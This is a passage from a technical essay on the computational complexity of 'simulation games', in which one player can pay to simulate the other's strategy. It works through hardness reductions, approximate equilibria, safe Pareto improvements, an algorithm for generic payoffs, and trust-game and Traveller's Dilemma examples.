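- If one player opts out and the other picks a vertex, the one who opts out gets 1 and the other loses 1.
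- All other combinations pay zero to both.

The table shows the game for k = 2 and a graph with two vertices on each side and all four possible edges. P1 chooses the row.

| | b₁ | b₂ | a₁ | a₂ | Opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| a₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 \* | 0, 0 | −2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| b₁ | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| b₂ | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
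| Opt out | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If P1 picks a₁ or a₂ with equal probability and P2 does the same with b₁ and b₂, each of them gets 1. P1 could try to copy P2 by picking b₁, but this gives 2 only half the time, for an average of 1. Opting out also gives 1. No deviation is better, so this is an equilibrium.

Removing the edge between a₂ and b₂ changes the cell marked with an asterisk to 0, 0. If the players still mix evenly, each averages 0.75 and would rather opt out. P1 could avoid the missing edge by always picking a₁, but P2 would then copy it and win 2, leaving P1 worse off. Copying gives P2 more than 1 on average whenever P1 picks a₁ more than half the time. The only equilibrium left is for both to opt out, which gives each zero.

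The same reasoning works for any graph. Suppose the players are in an equilibrium other than the one where both opt out. P1 never picks a vertex from P2's group, because that gives P1 more than opting out only if P2 picks the same vertex, and P2 would then prefer to opt out. The same goes for P2. Each player could get 1 by opting out, so each must get 1 in equilibrium, which requires an edge between every vertex P1 uses and every vertex P2 uses. If either player picked a vertex with probability above 1/k, the other would copy it, so each player must use at least k vertices. These vertices contain the required subgraph.

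So far, the construction establishes only when the base game has a good equilibrium. To guarantee that the game with simulation has one too, Kovařík and colleagues add two identical trust games with the following payoffs.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Walk out | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the full game, each player chooses an action from the graph game or from one of the trust games. If they choose from different games, both get zero. Without simulation, P2 would always defect in a trust game, so the trust games add no equilibrium with a payoff above zero.

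With mixed-strategy simulation, P2 can choose at random between several strategies, and P1 can simulate to learn which one P2 chose. Suppose P2 tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate in the first trust game or the second, and P1 always simulates. P1 then trusts P2 in the game P2 picked, so P1 gets 1 − c, where c is the cost of simulation, and P2 gets 1. Guessing would give P1 only 1/2, so this is an equilibrium for any c up to 1/2. With a single trust game, P1 would already know what P2 was going to do and would have no reason to simulate.

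Unlike Bobble in the Stackelberg equilibrium, P2 cannot gain by defecting with a small probability. P1 gets 1 whether it trusts a cooperator or walks out, so any chance of defection makes walking out better. The construction depends on this exact tie and on the assumption that P1 breaks it in P2's favour.

Kovařík and colleagues also prove that no equilibrium of the full game with simulation gives either player more than 1. If the graph contains the required subgraph, the base game already has an equilibrium that gives both players 1, so simulation cannot improve on it. If it doesn't, every equilibrium of the base game gives both players zero, while with simulation they can get 1 − c and 1. Simulation therefore helps only when the subgraph is missing, and it then raises each player's payoff, total welfare and the worse-off player's payoff, so the proof covers all five versions of the question.

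### NP-hard or co-NP-hard?

Simulation therefore helps exactly when the graph does *not* contain the subgraph. In the four-vertex example, it helps when an edge is missing. Two summary sentences in the 2025 proof state the reverse, and the theorem describes the problem as NP-hard. However, the individual steps of the proof support turning a "yes" to the graph problem into a "no" to the simulation question. Under reductions that preserve the answer, this makes the problem co-NP-hard, the same result as in 2023.

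The theorem is still correct as stated if NP-hardness is defined more loosely, using *Turing reductions*. These let an algorithm for one problem consult a solver for another and use the answers in any way, including reversing them. Under this definition, a problem is NP-hard exactly when it is co-NP-hard. This proof leaves open whether the simulation problem is NP-hard in the stricter sense.

Whether the problem is NP-hard or co-NP-hard makes no difference to the search for an efficient test, because an efficient method for either kind would show that P equals NP. It does affect what one person can prove to another. If every true claim that simulation helps had a short, checkable proof, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Someone who knows that simulation helps in a particular game can present the new equilibrium, but may have no short way to show that the base game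 has no equilibrium as good.

### How much of the difficulty comes from the base game

In both proofs, finding a good equilibrium with simulation takes almost no computation. Kovařík and colleagues show that when the cost of simulation is negative, one pass through the payoff table solves the simulation game, but deciding whether the solution improves on the game without simulation is still co-NP-hard.

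The benefit of simulation is easier to verify when the comparison is with one fixed outcome. Suppose Alice and Bobble know from experience that, without simulation, she walks out and both get nothing. They then need only one equilibrium of the simulation game that gives each of them more than zero. The equilibrium with payoffs of 16.25 and 25 is an example, and they can check it in a few lines. With a fixed baseline and pure-strategy simulation, every "yes" answer has a short proof of this kind. Finding such an equilibrium may still be difficult, because simulation games can be as hard to solve as games in general.

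The appropriate baseline depends on what the players could do without simulation. If they could move to a better equilibrium just by talking, crediting simulation with the gain would be misleading, which favours comparing with all base equilibria. The graph game shows a weakness of that standard. On a large graph, the players may have no practical way to find the subgraph on which the good base equilibrium depends, whereas the equilibrium with simulation requires only a coin toss and a willingness to simulate. By that standard, simulation does not help these players, even though it may be the only way they would ever get a good outcome.

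Finding the best strategy to commit to is easy by comparison. In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm published an efficient method for computing the best mixed commitment in a two-player game. For each of P1's actions, it finds the probabilities over P2's actions that give P2 the highest payoff while keeping P1's action a best response. The payoff and the conditions are linear in these probabilities, so linear programming can solve each case efficiently, and P2 then picks the best one. Bobble has only two cases, one for each of Alice's actions, and the better one is the Stackelberg equilibrium in which she trusts. A Nash equilibrium is harder to find because both players' strategies must be best responses, not only P1's, and there may be exponentially many combinations of actions over which the players could mix.

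Simulation at a low enough cost benefits both players in every generalised trust game without certain ties, but checking whether a game belongs to this class is also hard. The voting game with c = 0 in its payoff table shows why. If P2 can commit to an action, P2 votes against G and P1 does the same, so P1 gets t and P2 gets M + 1. The game is therefore a generalised trust game exactly when every equilibrium of G gives P1 less than t, and deciding whether this holds is co-NP-hard.

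Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 paper gives an upper bound that matches its hardness result, but for pure-strategy simulation a fairly good one follows from the definitions. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives P1 a payoff of at least t is a problem in NP. Binary search over t therefore finds the highest payoff P1 gets in any base equilibrium, and the same method works for P2. One more NP question settles whether the simulation game has an equilibrium that gives each player more than these amounts. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the input, so an efficient solver for NP problems would be enough to build the general test. Existing programs for satisfiability and similar problems often handle large practical cases well, so they could provide a test that is usually fast but not guaranteed to be.

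The known bound is weaker for mixed-strategy simulation. P2 has infinitely many mixed strategies, which Kovařík and colleagues reduce to a finite list that can grow exponentially with the number of P2's actions. They leave open the exact complexity of finding simulation equilibria.

### Settling for approximate equilibria

The graph game also suggests a way around the difficulty, which is to disregard very small gains. When k = 2, removing an edge lowers each player's payoff by a quarter. If there are 100 vertices on each side and k = 100, removing one of the 10,000 edges lowers the average payoff only from 1 to 0.9999. The exact equilibrium disappears, and the answer about simulation changes from "no" to "yes", but players who ignored a possible gain of 0.0001 would play as before.

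In an *ε-approximate equilibrium*, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every two-player game with n actions per player has such an equilibrium in which each player mixes over only on the order of log n actions. Their algorithm tries all the possibilities and takes time n^O(log n / ε²). This running time is called *quasi-polynomial* because it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n^(log₂ n) is about 2 × 10¹³, while 2ⁿ is roughly 10³⁰. In practice, the factor 1/ε² removes much of this advantage, because it multiplies the exponent by 100 when ε = 0.1.

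The method also works when the equilibrium has to meet conditions on payoffs. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, studied ten such problems, including whether some approximate equilibrium pays both players at least a given amount and whether one pays P1 at most a given amount. They show that for every ε below 1/8, these problems require quasi-polynomial time, up to small factors in the exponent, so no method can be much faster if the *exponential-time hypothesis* holds. This is the assumption that solving satisfiability problems with three literals per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables, and it is stronger than the assumption that P differs from NP.

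The proof by Deligkas and colleagues has to work even when the players make small mistakes, unlike the graph game. It starts from a game in which a referee sends random questions to two cooperating players who cannot communicate. The proof turns this into an ordinary two-player game and adds a part in which one player's gain is the other's loss. This forces both players to spread their choices almost evenly over the questions, even in an approximate equilibrium. In the graph game, the penalty for being copied does the same, but only when the players respond to every small gain.

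Approximation thus reduces the running time from exponential to quasi-polynomial, but probably no further for conditions of this kind. Deligkas and colleagues do not consider simulation, but their results are relevant because a game with pure-strategy simulation is an ordinary game with one extra row. The algorithm can therefore search both the base game and the simulation game for approximate equilibria with high payoffs.

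Approximation can also remove the incentive problem that simulation is supposed to solve. With a fee of 7, Alice always simulating and Bobble always cooperating is not an equilibrium, because Alice could save the fee by not simulating. But her payoffs in the trust game range from −100 to 25, so the fee is only 5.6 per cent of the range. At ε = 0.06 this outcome counts as an approximate equilibrium, and Bobble no longer needs to defect at all. An approximate test would therefore have to use an ε well below the rescaled simulation cost. When that cost is low, the 1/ε² factor in the running time becomes very large.

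### A parallel with safe Pareto improvements

Related research tries to compare games without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who chooses which game a group of agents will play. This person makes assumptions about how the outcomes of different games are related, for instance that players never use an action that is always worse than another, or that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. One game is a *safe Pareto improvement* on another if the assumptions guarantee that its outcome is better for the players.

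Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down, illustrates this. Suppose one version of the game has an extra action that no sensible player would use. A new game is made by removing that action, then doubling every remaining payoff and adding 4. Under the two assumptions above, the players will do whatever they would have done in the old game, and both will be better off. One can therefore recommend the new game without knowing who would have backed down.

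Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that inferring such improvements is co-NP-complete in general. The problem is in co-NP because one counterexample is enough to establish a "no": a set of outcomes that fits all the assumptions and in which the second game is not better. It is hard because a "yes" requires ruling out every such counterexample, much as a test for simulation has to rule out every good base equilibrium. Inferring safe improvements remains hard even when every game is small, because the number of games and assumptions can grow. The simulation problem, by contrast, involves only one base game and becomes hard as its payoff table grows.

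Oesterheld and Conitzer also find a broad condition that makes their problem easy. If the assumptions are *max-closed*, repeatedly combining pairs of them yields every valid conclusion in polynomial time. Roughly, assumptions are max-closed if the outcomes of each game can be ranked so that, whenever an assumption allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The two assumptions in the Chicken example meet this condition, as do two others that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider natural. The hardness proof uses a different kind of assumption, about how the players' choice of equilibrium in one game relates to their choice in another. The payoff tables alone would not justify such assumptions, but Oesterheld and Conitzer note that knowledge of the context might, for instance if some feature of the situation makes one equilibrium stand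 out.

The max-closed case gives some hope that natural restrictions will make the simulation problem easier too, but the method does not carry over directly. It describes outcomes as pairs of definite actions, so it cannot represent randomised play, which equilibria usually depend on when players can give up some payoff to simulate. The criteria also differ, because a safe improvement is better in every case the assumptions allow, whereas simulation counts as helpful if it adds one better equilibrium, even if the players never reach it.

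### What the hardness results leave open

Assuming that P differs from NP, the theorems rule out an efficient test that is correct for every game, but they don't show that any particular game is hard to test. In the trust game there are nine ways to choose which actions the players mix over, few enough to check by hand. With ten actions per player there are about a million, which a computer can check quickly by solving a small linear program for each. With 50 actions per player there are about 10³⁰, too many to check. The theorems therefore matter little to someone analysing a deal with a few options on each side, but they do matter for software meant to handle large games automatically.

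The hard games are also far from typical. They contain many identical payoffs, and they are built so that their equilibria correspond to the solutions of a puzzle. The theorems do not show how often such structures arise in practice. When payoffs are generic, there are no coincidental ties, and equilibria of the simulation game are easy to find if simulating subtracts little from the simulator's payoff. Even then, knowing an equilibrium of the simulation game is not enough to determine how good the best mixed equilibrium of the base game is.

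A description of simulation's effects that was exact and quick to check would amount to an efficient test, so Kovařík and colleagues have good reason not to expect a simple description of that kind. But a description could also be simple to state and slow to check, like the definition of a generalised trust game. A quick test could also return "unknown" in some cases and be correct whenever it returns "yes" or "no". For example, it could return "no" whenever the simulation cost exceeds the simple upper bound described earlier, since P1 then never simulates.

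## Games with generic payoffs and cheap simulation, where equilibria are easy to find

The payoff tables in the hardness proofs are full of ties. Kovařík and colleagues show that a simulation game is much easier to solve when payoffs are generic and the simulation cost c is above zero but below e₁, the first positive breakpoint. Every equilibrium is then either pure or has each player mixing over exactly two actions, and a computer can find all of them in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table.

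### A baseline and a deviation

In the simulation equilibrium of the trust game, Alice mixes trusting with simulating, and Bobble mixes cooperating with an occasional theft. Trusting and cooperating are the players' *baseline* actions, and theft is Bobble's *deviation*. As the simulation cost c falls, the deviation becomes rarer and the outcome approaches the baseline. Kovařík and colleagues prove that with generic payoffs and c below e₁, every equilibrium in which P1 sometimes simulates has this form: P1 mixes a baseline action a with simulation, and P2 mixes a baseline action b with one deviation d.

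The proof uses the fact that the value of information must equal c. As c falls to zero, so does this value, so in the limit P1's baseline action, a, must be a best response to every action P2 plays. With generic payoffs, P1 has only one best response to each action of P2, so a must be that response to b. If a is P1's best response to several of P2's actions, P2 picks the one it prefers, since P1 will play a against any of them, with or without simulating.

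The deviation d must be an action that P1 would answer differently from b, or P1 would have no reason to simulate. P2 must also be indifferent between b and d, so d must be better or worse than b depending on whether P1 simulates. A *tempting* deviation, such as theft, is better for P2 than b if P1 plays a without simulating, and worse if P1 simulates. A *hopeful* deviation is worse for P2 if P1 plays a without simulating, and better if P1 simulates. An example is preparing an honest service for a client who will probably walk out, in the hope that the client simulates first.

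For a tempting deviation, Kovařík and colleagues define the *attractiveness ratio*

r = (u₂(a, d) − u₂(a, b)) / (u₂(a, b) − u₂(br, d))

where u₂(br, d) is P2's payoff when P1 sees d and best-responds to it. The numerator is what P2 gains if P1 doesn't look, and the denominator is what P2 loses if P1 does. P2 is indifferent between b and d when P1 simulates with probability r/(1 + r). Theft in the trust game has a ratio of (150 − 25)/(25 − 0) = 5, which gives the familiar 5/6.

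If P2 has several tempting deviations, the one with the highest ratio matters, and it may not be the most lucrative. Suppose Bobble could also pad its bills, earning 40 if Alice doesn't simulate it and 24 if she does. The ratio is 15, so Alice would have to simulate 15 times in 16 to deter padding. At that rate, outright theft would earn Bobble only about 9. With generic payoffs, no two deviations have the same ratio, so P2 uses only one.

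If P1 simulates too often, P2 abandons b altogether for a hopeful deviation, and the first one to become worthwhile is the one with the highest inverse ratio, 1/r. Tempting deviations therefore set a minimum for P1's simulation rate, and hopeful ones set a maximum. In equilibrium, P1 simulates at exactly one of these two rates. If the minimum is above the maximum, the baseline has no equilibrium with simulation.

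P2's deviation rate follows from P1's indifference. By simulating, P1 avoids a loss of u₁(br, d) − u₁(a, d) whenever P2 deviates, so P2 must deviate with probability

q = c / (u₁(br, d) − u₁(a, d))

which is 7/100 in the trust game.

### Listing every equilibrium

The algorithm follows from this structure.

1. For each action of either player, find the other player's best response. Any two actions that are best responses to each other form a pure equilibrium.
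2. For each action a of P1, look at the actions of P2 to which a is the best response, and keep the one that pays P2 the most. This gives at most one baseline pair for each action of P1, and at most one for each action of P2.
3. For each baseline pair, find the tempting deviation with the highest ratio and the hopeful deviation with the highest inverse ratio.
4. For each baseline and deviation, calculate the two probabilities and check that no other action would pay either player more.

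With 50 actions per player, there are at most 50 baseline pairs and 100 candidates to check, compared with about 10³⁰ combinations of actions in a general game.

The list is complete for two reasons. When payoffs are generic, P1 does not always simulate in any equilibrium. When the simulation cost c is low, the mixed equilibria of the base game are no longer equilibria, because P1 would gain more than c by simulating.

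### An example with a better and a worse equilibrium

Alice and Bobble's original game is not generic, because both get zero when Alice walks out, whatever Bobble has chosen. The following constructed example changes the payoffs slightly so that Bobble's choice affects them even when she walks out. The simulation cost is 7.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 24 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, −1 | 1, 2 |
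| Simulate | 18, 24 | −6, 2 |

Whatever Alice does in the base game, Bobble does better by defecting, so the only equilibrium of that game is for Alice to walk out and Bobble to defect, with payoffs of 1 and 2. This is also the only pure equilibrium of the simulation game.

Alice's best response to cooperation is to trust, and her best response to defection is to walk out. This gives two baseline pairs.

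When Alice trusts and Bobble cooperates, defecting is a tempting deviation for Bobble. It gains 126 by defecting if Alice trusts blindly and loses 22 if she simulates. Alice must therefore simulate with probability 126/(126 + 22) = 126/148, or about 85 per cent. If Alice fails to notice a defection, she loses 100 instead of gaining 1, a difference of 101, so Bobble defects with probability 7/101.

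For the pair in which Alice walks out and Bobble defects, cooperation is a hopeful deviation. If Bobble cooperates instead, it loses 3 when Alice walks out and gains 22 when she simulates, so she simulates with probability 3/(3 + 22), or 12 per cent. Alice misses out on 25 if she walks out when Bobble cooperates, so Bobble cooperates with probability 7/25, or 28 per cent. Neither player gains from any other action in either case, so the simulation game has three equilibria.

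| Equilibrium | Alice | Bobble | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Walks out | Defects | 1, 2 |
| Good | Simulates 85%, otherwise trusts | Defects 7% | 16.34, 24 |
| Poor | Simulates 12%, otherwise walks out | Cooperates 28% | 0.72, 2 |

The option to simulate thus adds two equilibria. One is much better for both players, while the other leaves Alice worse off than before and Bobble no better off. The worse equilibrium persists as the simulation cost c approaches zero, with Alice still simulating 12 per cent of the time although Bobble hardly ever cooperates. Both new equilibria exist for c up to about 20.04, the game's first breakpoint.

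The two equilibria would respond differently to small changes in behaviour. In the good equilibrium, more defection leads Alice to simulate more, which leads Bobble to defect less. In the poor one, if Bobble cooperates slightly more than 28 per cent of the time, Alice gains by simulating more, and Bobble then gains by cooperating even more. If Bobble cooperates slightly less, she stops simulating, and he stops cooperating. Players who adjust to each other over time would therefore tend to move away from the poor equilibrium. The same is true of every equilibrium based on a hopeful deviation, because P1 wants to simulate when P2 deviates and P2 wants to deviate when P1 simulates.

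The original trust game has no such equilibrium, because Bobble loses nothing by cooperating with a client who walks out. Changing a payoff by a few thousand dollars in a cell the players hope to avoid created one.

### Breakpoints above the cheap range

The theorem guarantees a complete list only when c is below e₁, and finding e₁ may take a long time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that breakpoints exist by considering every combination of actions the players might mix over, which is impractical in a large game. The algorithm is still useful when e₁ is unknown, because its last step checks each candidate directly. Whatever it finds is therefore an equilibrium for the given c, but it may miss others if c is above e₁.

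The café game, in which two friends want to meet, shows how many breakpoints there can be above e₁. Suppose meeting at café i is worth xᵢ to P1, and missing each other is worth nothing. For any set of k cafés, there is a base equilibrium in which both friends mix over exactly that set. P2 chooses each café with a probability proportional to 1/xᵢ, so that P1 has no reason to prefer one to another. P1 then expects 1/Σ(1/xᵢ), where the sum covers the cafés in the set. If P1 knew where P2 was going, this would be k times as high. The value of information is therefore

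(k − 1) / Σ(1/xᵢ)

For three cafés worth 3, 4 and 6 to P1, there are breakpoints at 1.71, 2 and 2.4 for the three pairs of cafés and at 2.67 for all three together.

Kovařík and colleagues say there are at least 2ⁿ breakpoints for n cafés. Their argument gives only 2ⁿ − n, because all the equilibria in which the friends use a single café have a value of zero. The number still grows exponentially, and with 20 cafés it is more than a million.

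If P2 also values each café differently, the base game with 20 cafés has 1,048,575 equilibria, but the game with cheap simulation has only 39. In 20 of them, the friends meet at one café. In each of the other 19, their baseline is a café other than P2's favourite, and P2 sometimes goes to the favourite in the hope that P1 is simulating. The ties at zero in the table do not affect this count, because P1 still has a single best response to each café.

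Little is lost when these mixed equilibria disappear. Kovařík and colleagues show in their follow-up paper that, in games of this kind, both players do better in an equilibrium that uses fewer cafés.

### Hiding an arbitrary game behind a tie

If ties between payoffs are allowed, the equilibria of a game with simulation can be hard to find even when simulation is cheap. Kovařík and colleagues show this by placing an arbitrary game G, with payoffs between 0 and 1, inside a trust game.

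| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3, −1 | They play G |
| Walk out | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |

P1 prefers walking out to playing G, while P2 prefers playing G to cooperating. If P1 simulates and sees that P2 will defect, P1 walks out and P2 gets its worst payoff, −2. For any cost between 0 and 1/3, the simulation equilibria therefore resemble those of the original trust game. P1 mixes simulating with trusting, and P2 mostly cooperates but sometimes defects.

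Occasionally one player trusts without simulating, the other defects, and they play G. Each player's plan for G must be a best response to the other's, or that player could gain by changing it. The two plans therefore form an equilibrium of G. Conversely, every equilibrium of G gives a simulation equilibrium of the larger game. P2's payoff in G can be computed from the simulation rate p as 1/(1 − p) − 2.

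For example, let G be a game in which each player shows heads or tails. P1 gets 1 if they match, P2 gets 1 if they don't, and the other player gets nothing. In the only equilibrium of G, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. If simulating reduces P1's payoff by 0.09, P1 simulates 60 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts, planning heads or tails equally often. P2 cooperates 94 per cent of the time and defects with heads or tails 3 per cent of the time each. Both players mix over three actions, which cannot happen with generic payoffs when simulating reduces P1's payoff only slightly.

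If G is large, equilibria with simulation are as hard to find as equilibria in general. Finding an equilibrium in general is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but may have no efficient method of finding one. By contrast, an equilibrium without simulation is easy to find in the larger game, because P2 can always defect and P1 can always walk out.

The construction depends on P1 getting the same payoff, 3, from trusting a cooperator whether P1 planned heads or tails. If heads gave 3.01 instead, then for c below about 0.02, P2 would defect so rarely that the extra 0.01 would outweigh any advantage in G. P1 would always plan heads, P2 would always plan tails, and each would mix over only two actions. For larger c, the mix of three actions remains. Breaking the tie slightly therefore makes the game easy only for a small range of c. Generic payoffs guarantee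 that this range exists, but it may be too narrow to be useful.

### Which sequential games genericity excludes

Kovařík and colleagues note that their results for generic payoffs cover some but not all sequential games. The payoff table for a sequential game lists each player's complete plans, including what the player would do at points the game may never reach. Two plans that differ only at a point the game does not reach lead to the same outcome and payoffs. The table therefore contains ties even if every outcome has a different payoff.

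Leaving chance events aside, the table is free of these forced ties only if every decision in the game comes up however the players play, which essentially limits the game to simultaneous choices. A game has forced ties if one player can end it while the other still has a choice to make. In the original trust game, for example, Bobble's choice makes no difference once Alice has walked out, which is why the game has a continuous range of walk-out equilibria. A game also has forced ties if one player sees the other's move and can react to it, because that player's plan has to cover moves the other doesn't make.

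This restriction is serious because checking on a partner is most natural when the interaction has stages. The general result about baselines and deviations still holds in some of these games. It requires only that all of P1's best responses to any given action of P2 give P2 the same payoff, as they do in the original trust game. But with ties, the baseline and the deviation may each involve several actions, and there may be too many combinations to check quickly.

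### Comparing the result with the base game

Kovařík and colleagues recommend checking whether simulation would be beneficial before introducing it, and they write that for games with generic payoffs "this can be done cheaply". The check requires comparing the equilibria of the simulation game with those of the base game. Their algorithm solves the simulation game when the simulation cost c is below e₁, but cheap simulation does not make the base game's equilibria easier to find.

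A game may have far too many equilibria to list. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018) constructs a game with n actions per player and 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, none of which depends on coincidental ties. The game belongs to a class in which finding one equilibrium takes polynomial time, so comparing all the equilibria can be hard even when finding one is easy.

Games with random payoffs are the standard model of a generic game, and finding one equilibrium in them is usually easy. In a random two-player game with n actions per player, any given pair of actions is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/n², so there is one pure equilibrium on average. In large games the chance that there is none approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007), in *Nash Equilibria in Random Games*, showed that games without a pure equilibrium nearly always have one in which each player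 mixes over two actions. For payoffs from a uniform or normal distribution, the probability that a game has no such mixed equilibrium is at most of the order of 1/log n. An algorithm that checks single actions first and then pairs will therefore, with high probability, find an equilibrium in time of the order of n³ log log n.

Even this does not give a method that is fast on average. When it fails, the best general method may take up to about 2.6ⁿ steps, and the failure probability shrinks so slowly that these rare cases dominate the average. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as open for 20 years. The paper solves it for nearly all random games in which every payoff is 0 or 1, but those games have many tied payoffs.

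These methods all stop at the first equilibrium they find, but the comparison depends on the best ones. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits McLennan and Berg with showing in 2005 that, under certain assumptions about the payoffs, random games have an exponential number of equilibria on average. Berg and Weigt (1999), in *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, used methods from statistical physics to count the equilibria of large random games and found that most have the same typical payoff. We would therefore learn little about the best payoff available by sampling equilibria.

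Random games are also a poor model of a trust problem. If each player has 100 actions and all payoffs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a pure equilibrium, if one exists, gives each player about 0.99 on average. The pure-commitment equilibrium, which the players can get close to when simulation uses few resources, gives them about the same. Simulation adds almost nothing because a large random payoff table nearly always contains cells that are excellent for both players, and neither has a systematic incentive to deviate from them.

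Structured games can remain hard to solve after small random changes have removed every tie. *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) starts with a hard game, replaces each cell with a large block of copies, and adds a random game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The random game forces both players to spread their choices over many actions. When independent noise is then added to every payoff, it averages out within the blocks, and any equilibrium of the noisy game can be converted into an approximate equilibrium of the hard one. Finding one equilibrium therefore remains PPAD-hard, even though the noise doesn't shrink as the game grows. If the noise is continuous, these games have generic payoffs with probability 1.

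The voting game from the hardness proof also works with generic payoffs, at least when P1 gets paid to simulate. Every comparison that determines the players' votes is strict, so small changes in the payoffs don't affect the argument. Testing whether simulation helps in generic games is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a generic game has an equilibrium in which P1 gets a given payoff. The known proof that this second problem is NP-hard uses games with many ties, so it doesn't settle the generic case. Solving the simulation game quickly doesn't settle it either, and the theorems don't prove the claim that one can quickly determine whether simulation helps.

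A quick test that sometimes answers "unknown" is a more realistic aim. To answer "yes", it needs an upper limit on each player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the base game. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator picks a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and neither player can gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so each player's highest payoff in any correlated equilibrium can serve as the limit, and linear programming finds it efficiently. If some simulation equilibrium gives both players more than these limits, simulation helps. In the constructed trust game, defection is always better for Bobble, so the limits are 1 and 2, and the simulation equilibrium with payoffs of 16.34 and 24 exceeds both.

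To answer "no", we need the complete list of simulation equilibria, so c must be below e₁. We then need to find, for each equilibrium on the list, a base equilibrium that gives at least one player as much. The pure equilibria often suffice, and we can find them in one pass through the table. In the café game, every equilibrium with simulation gives P1 less than meeting at the baseline café, so cheap simulation does not help both friends.

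## Who gains when the simulator learns the exact action

When simulation lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly, it helps both players in the trust game but cannot help both friends in the café game. The difference depends on which action P2 would choose if it could commit openly to one, and how P1 would fare as a result. Kovařík and colleagues prove that both players gain in one class of games and that only the simulator can gain in another. They give individual examples of the other possible effects.

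### Both players gain: generalised trust games

In a generalised trust game, every pure-commitment equilibrium gives both players a strictly higher payoff than every Nash equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulation cost c is low enough, simulation here adds an equilibrium that both players strictly prefer to every equilibrium of the base game. The theorem still holds when P1 has several equally good replies, as long as P1's choice between them never affects P2's payoff.

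The proof constructs the new equilibrium. Let b be the action P2 would commit to and a be P1's best response to b, and assume for now that both are unique.

1. The pair (a, b) is not a Nash equilibrium of the base game, because it pays both players more than any Nash equilibrium does. P1 is already best-responding, so P2 must have a deviation d that pays it more than b when P1 plays a.
2. If P1 simulates and best-responds to d, P2 gets less than it would from b, or b would not be its best commitment. This also means that a is not P1's best response to d, so P1 gains by catching the deviation.
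3. P1 mixes a with simulation so that P2 is indifferent between b and d. If several deviations are tempting, d is the one with the highest attractiveness ratio. There are no hopeful deviations, because b already pays P2 the most when P1 simulates.
4. P2 mixes b with d so that P1 is indifferent between a and simulating. The probability of d is proportional to c.
5. When c is low, P2 nearly always plays b, so P1 would lose by switching to any action other than a.

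In this equilibrium P2 gets u₂(a, b), exactly what it would get by committing. P1 gets

u₁(a, b) − c × (u₁(a, b) − u₁(a, d)) / (u₁(br, d) − u₁(a, d))

where br is P1's best response to d. In the trust game this is 25 − 1.25c. As c falls to zero, both payoffs approach those of the commitment outcome. There is a definite gap between that outcome and the best payoffs in the base game, because the set of Nash equilibria is closed. Once c is low enough, P1's loss is smaller than the gap.

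If P1 has several best responses to b, it may have to mix over them while P2 mixes over several deviations. Kovařík and colleagues find the right mixtures by solving an auxiliary game in which P1 tries to minimise its loss from not simulating and P2 tries to maximise the attractiveness ratio of its deviation. This game is finite, so it has an equilibrium. If P2 has several equally good commitments and no single reply is best against all of them, P1 simulates every time and P2 chooses among those commitments at random.

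The Traveller's Dilemma is a generalised trust game that looks different from Alice's deal with Bobble. An airline has lost two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller to claim a whole-dollar value from $2 to $100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays both travellers that amount. Otherwise, it pays the lower claim plus $2 to the traveller who claimed less, and the lower claim minus $2 to the other. Each traveller wants to undercut the other by a dollar, so in the only Nash equilibrium both claim $2. But if P2 could commit to claiming $100, P1 would claim $99 and get $101, and P2 would get $97.

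Suppose P1 can simulate P2 for 10 cents in the Traveller's Dilemma. In equilibrium, P1 simulates two-thirds of the time and otherwise claims $99, while P2 claims $100 90% of the time and otherwise claims $99. P1 gets $100.80 on average and P2 gets $97, compared with $2 each without simulation. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, had already used this game to argue for commitment as a way of solving games. They note that experiments do not support the $2 equilibrium, and that the best mixed commitment gives both travellers the same payoff, close to the best they could achieve together.

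The theorem guarantees that a better equilibrium exists, but the players may not reach it. Both travellers claiming $2 is still an equilibrium at any non-negative fee, because P1 learns nothing by simulating someone who is certain to claim $2. Simulation can also add worse equilibria in generalised trust games. In the one constructed in the previous section, one of the new equilibria leaves Alice with 0.72 instead of 1.

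In some generalised trust games, however, the old equilibrium disappears. In the constructed example below, a client (P1) can trust a supplier (P2) or bring a lawyer.

| | Honest | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Bring a lawyer | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

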